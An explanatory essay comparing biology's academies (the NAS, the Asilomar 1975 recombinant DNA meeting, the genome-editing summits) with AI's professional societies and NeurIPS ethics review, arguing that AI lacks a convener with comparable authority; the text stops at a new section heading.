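# Why artificial intelligence has no scientific body with the authority of biology's academies

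## Where biology's academies get their authority, 1863–2023

A scientific convener is a body that can bring a field's leading researchers together and whose conclusions other researchers, and often governments, treat as the field's own. Researchers turn to one when they face a question that no single laboratory can settle for the rest, such as whether a new kind of experiment is safe, what precautions it needs, or whether everyone should stop for a while. The convener chooses whom to invite, organises their debate, records what they agree on and gives the result to someone who can act on it. Few of the many organisations that can gather eminent scientists can also produce a document that scientists who did not attend will follow.

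National academies usually convene life scientists. They are bodies of scientists who elect their own members and advise their government. The US National Academy of Sciences and the UK's Royal Society are the best known. In 1973 molecular biologists took their worries about gene splicing to the American academy, and three years later laboratories across the United States were working under rules that grew out of that request. Artificial intelligence (AI) has plenty of societies, prizes, companies and expert panels, but researchers and governments do not treat any of them as the voice of the field in the way that biologists treated the Academy. The history of how biologists came to do so, and where the arrangement failed them, is well documented.

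### A private body with a public duty

Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences during the Civil War, and Abraham Lincoln signed the act on 3 March 1863. The charter named fifty founding members and let them fill their own vacancies and write their own rules. The Academy is therefore private, and no president can appoint or dismiss its members. But the charter also requires it to investigate any question of science that a government department puts to it. The government covers the expenses but pays no fee.

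Existing members nominate and elect new ones every year for their original research, and nobody can apply. Election is one of the higher honours in American science, which helps to explain why busy people serve unpaid on the Academy's committees, though many committee members do not belong to the Academy. The Academy set up the National Research Council in 1916 to bring in people from outside its membership, and it later gained two sister bodies, for engineering (1964) and medicine (1970). The three now work together as the National Academies.

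Their main product is the consensus study, a report that a committee of experts writes and endorses as a whole. A federal agency, Congress or sometimes a foundation requests the study and agrees on a written statement of the task with the academies' staff. After the governing board approves the project, staff choose a provisional committee, typically a dozen or so volunteers with different expertise and views, and post the names so that outsiders can object. Nominees declare their financial interests, and the academies drop anyone with a conflict unless they can find nobody else with the needed knowledge, in which case they disclose the conflict. The committee can take evidence in public but deliberates in private, without the sponsor. It must answer comments from outside reviewers before the academies will publish the report, and it learns the reviewers' names only on publication. Since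 1997 federal law has required the main safeguards (published names, the conflict check and a balanced committee) for any academy study an agency intends to rely on. Sponsors pay for the studies, so the academies depend heavily on the agencies they advise. Cuts in federal contracts exposed this weakness in 2025.

### Gene splicing and the Academy, 1971–1974

The procedure was looser in the early 1970s, when it met its best-known test. This was the controversy over recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the controversy to a telephone call. Donald Fredrickson had directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, at the height of the dispute. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes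 tumours in hamsters, to genes from a bacterium. That June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, rang him to object that the work might put tumour genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues, and that autumn he postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

Two years later the technique had spread beyond one laboratory. At the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting of specialists, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cut DNA so that pieces from different sources would stick together. Two researchers from Cambridge asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning those still present voted, within about half an hour, to send a letter to two existing bodies, the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute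 of Medicine, asking for a committee on the subject. They also voted to publish the letter.

Philip Handler, the Academy's president, passed the letter to the Academy's Assembly of Life Sciences, whose executive committee asked Singer who might take charge. She suggested Berg. Time's *Doomsday* described the Academy as having "bounced the problem right back" to the molecular biologists. Berg chose six colleagues, among them David Baltimore and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and they met for one day at MIT on 17 April 1974. Berg later recalled Norton Zinder remarking that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments. The group decided to tell them.

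*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which became known as the Berg letter, appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Its eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing two kinds of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. Type 1 experiments would build new plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, that might carry antibiotic resistance or toxin genes into bacteria that had none. Type 2 experiments would link DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently, such as a plasmid. The signatories also urged colleagues to think hard before joining any animal DNA to bacterial DNA, asked the NIH director to consider appointing an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that they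 were acting on judgments of potential risk, with few experimental data.

The eleven signed as a committee of the Academy's Assembly of Life Sciences, with its endorsement. According to Fredrickson, the endorsement came only in the last stages of drafting and helped dispel any impression that a few Americans had halted a science on impulse. The Academy contributed its name and a review, and the molecular biologists supplied nearly everything else.

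The result was a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to research. It lasted about seven months and covered only the two types of experiment in the letter, which is less than later accounts of a halt to gene splicing suggest. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everybody observed it. Nobody could check, so the second claim means only that no breaches are known, but it is plausible. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who was already doing Type 1 experiments, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop. The field was small enough for researchers to know one another's projects, and two of the signatories, Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had worked out the method that everyone else wanted to use.

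### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines, 1975–1979

The international meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The Academy sponsored the meeting, and the National Cancer Institute (part of the NIH) and the National Science Foundation paid for it. Attendance was by invitation, and Berg settled the final list himself. Nearly all the scientists came from universities and public or charitable institutes. Fredrickson's list of participants includes only about half a dozen people from companies or company laboratories, such as General Electric and Merck.

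Working groups had drafted papers in advance on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms, and technical talks took up most of the three days. Baltimore told the opening session that if the people in the room could not agree, there was no one else to turn to. On the Wednesday evening, a panel of lawyers described the prospect of government regulation, lawsuits from injured laboratory workers, and perhaps even the Secretary of Labor having final authority over the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

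The organisers spent that night writing a provisional statement, and on the last morning they went through it with the meeting section by section. Berg wanted to avoid votes, but Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, forced one by proposing that the pause end and work resume with appropriate safeguards. An overwhelming majority raised their hands in favour. Just before lunch Berg called a vote on the whole text, and one participant counted about four hands against.

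Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, concluded that most recombinant DNA work could go ahead, provided that experimenters built containment into the design and matched it as closely as they could to the estimated risk. They recommended that precautions be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved, and proposed four levels of containment.

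| Containment | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Ordinary clinical-laboratory practice: lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that should not make the host organism appreciably more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that throws up aerosols |
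| Moderate | A real chance of producing an agent that causes disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, negative air pressure, hosts that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Possible severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, a change of clothes and a shower, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened hosts |

Much of the optimism at the meeting rested on those weakened hosts, strains of bacteria and viruses that researchers would genetically alter so they could not live in the wild. The organisers advised against a few experiments for the time being because they looked too dangerous even for the highest containment level: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture able to make a harmful product. They admitted that they knew little about whether laboratory bacteria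 survive in the outside world, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying the DNA of higher organisms could infect an animal.

On 28 February, the day after the conference closed, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The National Academy of Sciences did not finish its own review until 20 May. In a notice attached to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the Academy certified that a governing board had approved the project as one of national importance and that the committee's members had been chosen for scholarly competence and balance, an early version of today's checks.

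Fredrickson issued the full guidelines on 23 June 1976. He kept the Asilomar scheme and made it more exact. Physical containment ran from P1 (standard practice) to P4 (air locks, protective clothing, showers). Biological containment ran from EK1, the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a crippled strain that researchers had also tested by feeding it to animals. From EK2 upwards, the guidelines required that on average only one bacterium in 100 million survive outside the laboratory.

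The guidelines had force because the NIH paid for the great majority of recombinant DNA projects, so a laboratory that ignored them put its grants at risk. The NIH (1976) applied them to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Fredrickson chose guidelines over regulations because scientists would accept them more readily and the NIH could revise them as knowledge grew, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. By January 1979 experiments with *E. coli* had done no harm, and the NIH eased the containment rules.

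The scientists wrote the rules, and most would probably have kept them out of professional duty, but a federal agency backed the rules and could withdraw funding. Scientists close to the academies tend to remember all this as self-regulation, which seems half right. *Overview and Context*, by Jamieson, Mazza and Kearney, two of them on the National Academies' staff, credits Asilomar with confirming the importance of self-regulation.

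### Six sources of authority

Six things in this story made people act on what a roomful of scientists had agreed.

- Recognised membership: the people who spoke for molecular biology were people whom molecular biologists already regarded as their leaders, and they spoke in the name of an academy whose members other scientists had elected.
- Agreed procedure: participants worked from draft papers, debated a common text in the open and voted on it, and the Academy then reviewed the result.
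- Independence: the scientists wrote the conclusions themselves, and neither a company nor the agency that paid for the meeting could overrule them.
- Access to evidence: researchers told one another what they had done, unpublished experiments included, so the group could judge the hazard from the actual work.
- A lever, meaning the means by which a recommendation becomes a condition: the NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that ignored the rules.
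- A government that listens: the NIH had a committee ready to receive the statement and adopted it within a day.

The list is this reference's own, meant for assessing other bodies, and a historian might well divide the case differently. The six items on it were not equally strong in 1975.

Independence was the weakest. The scientists were free of outside control, but they were ruling on their own research, which was why Berg had invited most of them. Science for the People, an activist group that included bacterial geneticists, wrote to the conference that it did not think molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own, but the meeting never formally discussed the letter. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff raised a similar objection to the NIH, which was about to police research that it also funded. The scientists had hoped to avoid a public quarrel, but the city council of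 Cambridge, Massachusetts, held contentious hearings and set up its own biohazards committee. In 1978 the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare had lay members added to the NIH committee. Fredrickson had reservations at first but later supported the change, because the lay members helped to calm the politics.

### Dissenters and private firms

The agreement was not unanimous either. "About four" hands went up against the statement, but at least five people may have raised them: Joshua Lederberg, Watson, Cohen, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. Watson and Cohen had signed the letter that started the moratorium. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Watson and Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, objected to the substance. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) summarises their warning that rules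 against risks nobody could quantify might bring the police into the laboratory. Xconomy counts only these two as dissenters, but Fredrickson's longer list is safer because he worked from the conference tapes and interviews. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, dissented in the other direction. His one-man minority report asked for safer hosts before anyone recombined animal viruses, and within a day the rest of his working group had moved towards his position. The statement took effect despite the objections because the NIH needed a text it could use, and a large majority was enough for that.

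The rules applied more or less only to federally funded research. The original guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), though other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded. The government's official position, given in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, was that it had no statutory power to make a privately funded institution comply. The most it could offer was faster handling of a patent application if the applicant certified that it was following the guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's history says that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled private laboratories to obey, which is hard to reconcile with that position. The version of the guidelines printed in the Federal Register (1994)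 still had a section on voluntary compliance separate from the section on compliance.

This gap did little damage in the 1970s because few private laboratories used the technique, many companies came forward voluntarily, and some states and cities passed rules of their own. An academy whose authority depends on conditions attached to public grants has much less influence in a field where companies fund the leading research themselves.

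### Genome editing, 2015–2023

Forty years after Asilomar, biologists tried a similar method on a harder problem. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, had made it feasible to edit the genes of human embryos. Biologists call such editing heritable, or germline, because the resulting children may pass the changes on, whereas somatic editing alters cells in one patient's body. The academies had some reason for confidence, since many universities had voluntarily adopted their 2005 guidelines on embryonic stem cells. In December 2015 the US academies of science and medicine, the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a three-day summit in Washington. Baltimore writes in *Perspectives on AI from Across the Disciplines* that Asilomar "set the stage" for it. Some of the same people were also involved, since Baltimore and Berg were among the twelve organisers who signed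 the closing statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (Thrasher, Baltimore and colleagues).

The organisers concluded that clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus that the use was appropriate. *On Human Gene Editing*, the text that the National Academies published, also acknowledged that each nation has the final say over research on its territory, and asked for a standing international forum. An inspector could check a condition from 1975 such as whether a laboratory had an air lock, but nobody had the job of certifying that society had reached a consensus.

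When the organisers of the second summit on human genome editing arrived in Hong Kong in late November 2018, they learned that twin girls had been born the month before from embryos edited by one of their invited speakers, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He had edited CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, who chaired the 2018 and 2023 summits respectively, describe the episode in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*. The committee had not known of the experiment when it invited He. It kept him on the programme for the sake of openness, and he spoke to some 400 people in the hall and more than a million online. Baltimore then called the experiment irresponsible and said, "There has been a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community."

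Of the six sources of authority, the 2015 summit had eminent members, a procedure and reasonable independence, but it lacked the other three. The organisers had no evidence to act on, because He Jiankui had not told them about his experiment. They controlled no grants that they could withhold from a researcher in Shenzhen, and they addressed every government at once rather than one in particular. The Chinese state punished him instead, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison.

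Leading biologists condemned He but disagreed about what to do next. *Gene Editing* (2018), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, collected the first reactions. Francis Collins, the NIH director, called for a "binding international consensus on limits". George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, argued at the summit that the field was technically ready for responsible clinical use, according to a reporter who was there. The summit's closing statement took a middle position, calling clinical trials irresponsible for now but saying it was time to define a rigorous pathway towards them. Then Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and colleagues called for an explicit, temporary global moratorium on making edited children, which would not have applied to laboratory research. Many scientists resisted even that. Lander, Baylis and Daley had all signed the 2015 statement, which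 was worded broadly enough to win support from people who wanted quite different things.

By 2020 organisations around the world had issued more than five dozen statements on the ethics of heritable editing. At a third summit, in London in March 2023, organisers from eleven countries reaffirmed that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". They gave much of their attention to the price of somatic therapies that by then worked.

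Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, who ran the summits, make modest claims for them. They think a statement can give scientists and the public a reference point, which organisers can update as the science moves. In Hong Kong, the 2015 statement gave them grounds to condemn He within hours. But they think a statement cannot stop someone determined to ignore it, and they point out that the scientific community has no means of monitoring laboratories worldwide. They know of no attempts at heritable editing since He's, but are reluctant to credit the statements. Their caution is sound, because without monitoring an absence of known cases proves little, and laws in many countries, the technical risks and He's prison sentence would each discourage imitators. For AI, they recommend guiding principles as a suitable step for scientific leaders in the meantime, and accept that stricter governance may be necessary.

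### Evidence, synthesis and consensus

These episodes involved different kinds of work. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes three tasks at the border of research and policy. Evidence generation means producing findings, which he calls rigorous when the methods behind them are transparent, replicable and sound. Evidence synthesis means collecting and grading existing findings in a form policymakers can use. Consensus formation is a procedure by which a field's experts work out what they agree on and record where they do not. He defines consensus as general agreement among experts that rests on rigorous evidence built up over time. He considers the procedure legitimate if the participants have the expertise and other scientists can readily join in, and credible if it rests on evidence and is free of outside coercion.

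The gene splicers did all three, though not in a neat order. An earlier meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, was mostly synthesis. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence that known viruses cause cancer in people and found nothing to support a single case. The famous 1975 meeting reached a consensus before much of the relevant evidence existed. Attendance was by invitation only, so the meeting would do poorly on Bommasani's test of inclusiveness. The participants also lacked time to absorb some of the evidence that did exist, including one working group's argument that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth took up that argument and concluded that the danger was not a serious hazard, and the NIH later relaxed its rules.

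Bommasani finds that the AI field produces plenty of evidence but has only a few new mechanisms for synthesizing it and no established process for forming consensus. He wrote before the United Nations set up its scientific panel on AI, and thought the panel's role was still unclear. He suggests that NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, could take on the job of forming consensus.

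## AI's professional societies and conferences, 1979–2022

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which Bommasani would like to see forming consensus, is one of four organisations through which AI researchers have mostly run their own affairs. The oldest is the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which computer scientists founded in 1947 and which gives the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Two older societies merged in 1963 to form the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). In 1979 AI researchers founded their own society, now called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). NeurIPS first met in 1987. A non-profit foundation runs it, and it has authors, reviewers and ticket-holders but no members.

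None of the four has a statutory duty to advise a government, unlike the National Academy of Sciences. Anyone with a professional interest can join the ACM, the IEEE or AAAI by paying a subscription. All three also name fellows for distinguished work, which is closer to how the Academy picks its members, but the fellows do not meet as a body to answer questions. The societies mainly publish research and run the conferences where researchers present it.

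### Codes without licences

ACM members agree to follow its code of ethics. Under the 2018 edition, they should take extraordinary care to find and reduce the risks of systems that use machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should either keep reassessing it in use or not deploy it. Read literally, this would bind any member working on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day), because nobody can fully predict what such a system will do. The ACM handles complaints in confidence, and there is no publicly known case of it disciplining a member for releasing a model.

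| Body | Whom it can punish | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ACM, IEEE | Members, and authors and reviewers for their publications | Expulsion, or a ban on publishing with the society |
| AAAI | Members, authors and people at its events | Exclusion from the society, its publications and its events |
| NeurIPS | That year's authors, reviewers and attendees | Rejection of a paper, or exclusion from the conference |
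| US state medical board | Every doctor practising in the state | Loss of the licence to practise |
| US state engineering board | Engineers who hold its licence | Loss of the licence |

An AI researcher can keep the same job after the ACM expels them, whereas a doctor who loses a licence cannot legally treat patients. The contrast with engineering is weaker, because most American engineers who work for manufacturers need no licence, although state boards do license those who sign off bridges and buildings.

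Computing came close to becoming a licensed profession. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, but in 1999 the ACM's council opposed licensing because it judged that too little was known about software engineering for a licence to assure anyone of safety. Licensing boards offered a national examination in software engineering from 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after fewer than a hundred people had taken it.

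In May 2019, after the United States put the Chinese company Huawei under export restrictions, the IEEE barred employees of Huawei and 68 affiliates from reviewing other people's unpublished papers. It lifted the restrictions about a week later, according to Synced's *NeurIPS Paper Reviews Released, Controversies Resurface*. The IEEE acted within days because the law seemed to require it, and it did not claim to be judging anyone's research.

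### Journals and preprints

Medical journals can also enforce research standards. In 2004 the editors of several leading journals announced that they would refuse to publish clinical trials that researchers had not publicly registered beforehand. Drug companies and universities needed the publications, so they registered thousands of trials in the months around the 2005 deadline.

AI has no scientific body with the authority of biology's academies. Conferences publish most of its important papers, but authors usually post a preprint, an unreviewed version, first. Most use arXiv, a free server whose moderators check that a paper is scholarly and on topic but do not assess whether it is right or whether the work was wise. OpenAI posted its paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in May 2020 and began offering outside developers access to the model in June. NeurIPS presented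 the paper in December and gave it a best-paper award. If the reviewers had rejected the paper, it would have missed the award, but developers would already have been using the model for months.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

AAAI once gathered leading researchers to consider the long-term risks of their work. Its president at the time, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI asked the panel to assess which public fears about AI were realistic and to consider whether the field needed research guidelines. The members, who included Barbara Grosz, Tom Dietterich and Margaret Boden, split into three groups, on long-term concerns, nearer-term problems, and law and ethics. They conferred by email and phone for several months and met at Asilomar at the end of February 2009.

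Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, say they chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also had the biologists' 1975 conference there in mind, and hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the one it produced. They thought the circumstances were otherwise different, because the biologists had met during a moratorium, while a new technique was spreading fast, whereas AI researchers in 2009 were openly disappointed with their progress.

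Molecular biologists had raised the alarm about their own experiments, whereas the warnings about AI came from futurists, novelists and film-makers. Some panelists saw the study partly as a response to the urgency non-experts felt. Selman later recalled that the panel found these warnings too alarmist.

The panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group that studied the question proposed explaining to the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. Members still saw value in research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. The group on nearer-term problems warned that criminals or hostile governments might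 build malicious software that learns about its victims, though the chairs knew of no such case at the time.

The interim report gives these judgments without the reasoning. It contains no vote, probability estimates or research guidelines, and it does not record how many members disagreed. Springer reprinted it in 2012 in a collection on the singularity, still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, and AAAI does not seem to have issued a final version.

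In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman wrote that the panel had thought AI needed careful study but no urgent action. He added that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

Horvitz (2014) explains in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that many of the panel's questions were too hard to settle in a single meeting, so he looked for a host that could keep a study going for a century. He chose Stanford University as the most stable option. A standing committee there appoints a panel to report every five years on AI's effects on people and society, and the first two reports appeared in 2016 and 2021. The reports are useful surveys, but no government had asked for them, and the field's own society had handed its long-term questions to a single university.

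### The Asilomar AI Principles, 2017

The next attempt to use Asilomar came from outside the societies. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit founded in 2014, held a conference there in early January 2017 as a sequel to one in Puerto Rico two years earlier. The institute wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision and, if so, what it was. Academics and people from industry attended.

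The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar principles were written. Staff condensed existing opinions on how people should manage AI into a list, then revised it heavily after surveying the participants. At the conference, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several versions of one. The organisers then polled all participants on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

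This procedure was in some respects more careful than the biologists' in 1975, but the 90 per cent threshold favoured statements that required nobody to give anything up. The fifth principle is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The twenty-second calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that improve or copy themselves, without specifying any, whereas the biologists had specified air locks and negative air pressure.

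People who signed the principles did not necessarily agree on the hard questions either. The nineteenth principle, Capability Caution, advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld of the University of Washington signed, but told the Institute that this principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was close, and he was much more worried about jobs.

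The Future of Life Institute now counts 5,720 signatures on the *Asilomar AI Principles*. When the total was about 3,500, roughly a third came from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and research leaders at Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed the text. In August 2018, California's legislature unanimously passed a resolution supporting the principles (Future of Life Institute, 2018), but it put no duty on any company. Nobody monitors whether signatories follow the principles or can withhold anything from those who do not.

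In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced their own forum, the Partnership on AI, and brought in charities and academics to work out good practice with them. Its guidance is voluntary. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned in October 2020, saying it had seen no evidence that the Partnership had changed how its corporate members behaved.

### NeurIPS and its ethics rules, 2020–2023

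The nearest thing to a binding norm in AI research came from NeurIPS. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad, on society. The conference's communications chair told VentureBeat (*NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*) that if a technical reviewer flagged a paper, reviewers with expertise in ethics would also assess it, and its acceptance would depend on both assessments. Authors also had to disclose their funding and competing interests.

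The rule had some force in its first year. According to the chairs' account, reprinted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to the ethics reviewers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition of changes, such as removing a problematic dataset. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) says the conference could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone that year, but the chairs' figures contradict this and are the better evidence.

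For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements from the accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, and about 10 per cent of authors in effect declined to write one, the shortest answer being "Not applicable". Authors opted out in a quarter of the papers on theory, but in only 1 or 2 per cent of those on applications or social questions. Words for benefits outnumbered words for harms, though Ashurst and colleagues regard that count as a crude measure. They cite a survey in which just under half the authors had spent less than an hour on their statements. The longest statement, 4,337 words in the GPT-3 paper, covered misuse, fairness and energy use.

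The next year's chairs dropped the compulsory section, partly in response to feedback from authors. They replaced it with a checklist that included a question on whether the authors had discussed possible negative effects, and answering "no" was not grounds for rejection. Liu and colleagues found a discussion of social impact in only 32.9 per cent of the 2021 papers. Of the 231 they read closely, 26 proposed a way to reduce the harm and five had taken steps to reduce it. Authors often blamed malicious users or bad data, which they could not control.

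Ethics review grew as the compulsory statement disappeared. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the review as "educational, not prohibitive". The conference had 105 ethics reviewers, and reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which got in after changes, and rejected one from the main track because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. The 265 flagged papers are not comparable with the 13 in 2020, because only papers with strong technical reviews went forward that year.

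Reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an ethical problem, and in 97 per cent of the flagged papers only one reviewer had raised the concern. To test its reviewing that year, NeurIPS had sent 882 papers to two committees each. One set of committees flagged 23 of them and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one, so the flags were not purely random. Late in the process, the chairs found more cases by searching for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn.

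The computational linguists judged a similar experiment more harshly. The programme chairs of NAACL, their North American conference, wrote in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) that a programme committee is "not the best group" to make sure research meets ethical standards. They wanted the review done before authors submitted a paper, which seems right, because conference reviewers see the work when it is finished, while the biologists' rules applied before anyone started an experiment.

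NeurIPS has kept and formalised the system. It published a Code of Ethics in 2023, when reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.77 per cent of submissions, according to NeurIPS (2023). NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) allows area chairs, the senior reviewers who decide on papers, to reject papers for gross violations "in rare situations". The norm requires authors to answer the questions but hardly limits what anyone may build.

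### The argument for weak societies

Some researchers would say all this did the field good. Results spread faster in AI than in almost any other science because nobody had to approve them, and students and small companies could reproduce a new method within weeks of a preprint. In 2018 more than 3,000 researchers defended this openness by pledging not to write for, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that would charge readers.

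A powerful society might also have backed the wrong ideas. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, many leading researchers regarded neural networks, the basis of today's systems, as a dead end, and they would have controlled any society that decided who could practise or publish. Similarly, if governments had treated the AAAI panel's judgment as final in 2009, they would have had an official reason to ignore loss of control. By Selman's account, many researchers had changed their minds within five years.

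This is a good argument against licensing researchers or giving one body control of publication, but a weaker one against having a body that convenes scientists, as biologists did. The Academy never decided which research was interesting, and the containment rules covered only a limited class of experiments. Biologists now post preprints too, and still follow the NIH's rules. The panel could also have corrected its mistake by meeting again a few years later with the new evidence, but AAAI had no standing procedure for doing that.

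### Where the societies stand in 2025 and 2026

Of the six sources of authority, the societies do best on recognised membership. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and Bommasani reports that Google Scholar ranks it seventh among all scientific publications by citations. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that main-track submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. But nobody at the conference has a mandate to speak for the other participants, and the growth has forced it to rely on more first-time area chairs.

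The agreed procedures are for judging papers. The ACM and AAAI held the eighth edition of their joint conference on AI, ethics and society in Madrid in October 2025. FAccT, the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, has an ethics check. Its reviewers flagged 45 papers in 2025, most often because the papers did not mention approval by a research-ethics committee (FAccT, 2025). This is routine scholarly work, and none of it produces a common position on a disputed question. AAAI surveyed researchers in 2025, but a survey only records opinions people already hold.

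Independence is the most awkward of the six for NeurIPS. Bommasani lists three ties to the AI industry: the many company staff who attend, the make-up of the conference's leadership and its heavy dependence on industry funding. He thinks the conference could manage the problem with rules like those it uses for conflicts of interest in reviewing. That may work for a single paper, where a reviewer with a conflict can step aside, but it would be harder for a statement on what frontier companies should do, because the conference as a whole would have the conflict. Ashurst and colleagues found that 13 per cent of the 2020 papers had a Google author and about a third had authors from both industry and universities. None of this shows that a sponsor has ever changed a decision.

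The two chairs of the 2026 ethics review are employees of Microsoft Research and Intel. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (Hyland and Moss, 2026) describes a procedure that keeps flags confidential and lets researchers whose papers are accepted choose whether to publish their ethics reviews. This protects researchers from unfair suspicion, but few outsiders can learn what the conference considers unacceptable. In 2021 the reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private, and Liu and colleagues could study only 50 papers. A more basic problem is that reviewers see only what researchers choose to submit and have no right to inspect a company's unpublished models.

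The ACM has policy committees that comment on proposed laws in the United States and Europe, but no government agency has a committee ready to adopt what they write, as the NIH had for biologists in February 1975.

NeurIPS can reject papers, and lately it has used this power mostly to protect its own reviewing. In 2025 it reversed 11 decisions because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. In 2026 the organisers of its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, used a detector of AI-written text to check whether submissions followed the conference's policy on AI use. They decided to reject 178 submissions without review, 18.4 per cent of the total, and to ask for evidence of substantial human work on another 123, according to NeurIPS (2026). By comparison, ethics review led to five rejections from the main track in 2020 and 2021 combined.

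## How frontier research moved into companies, 2012–2026

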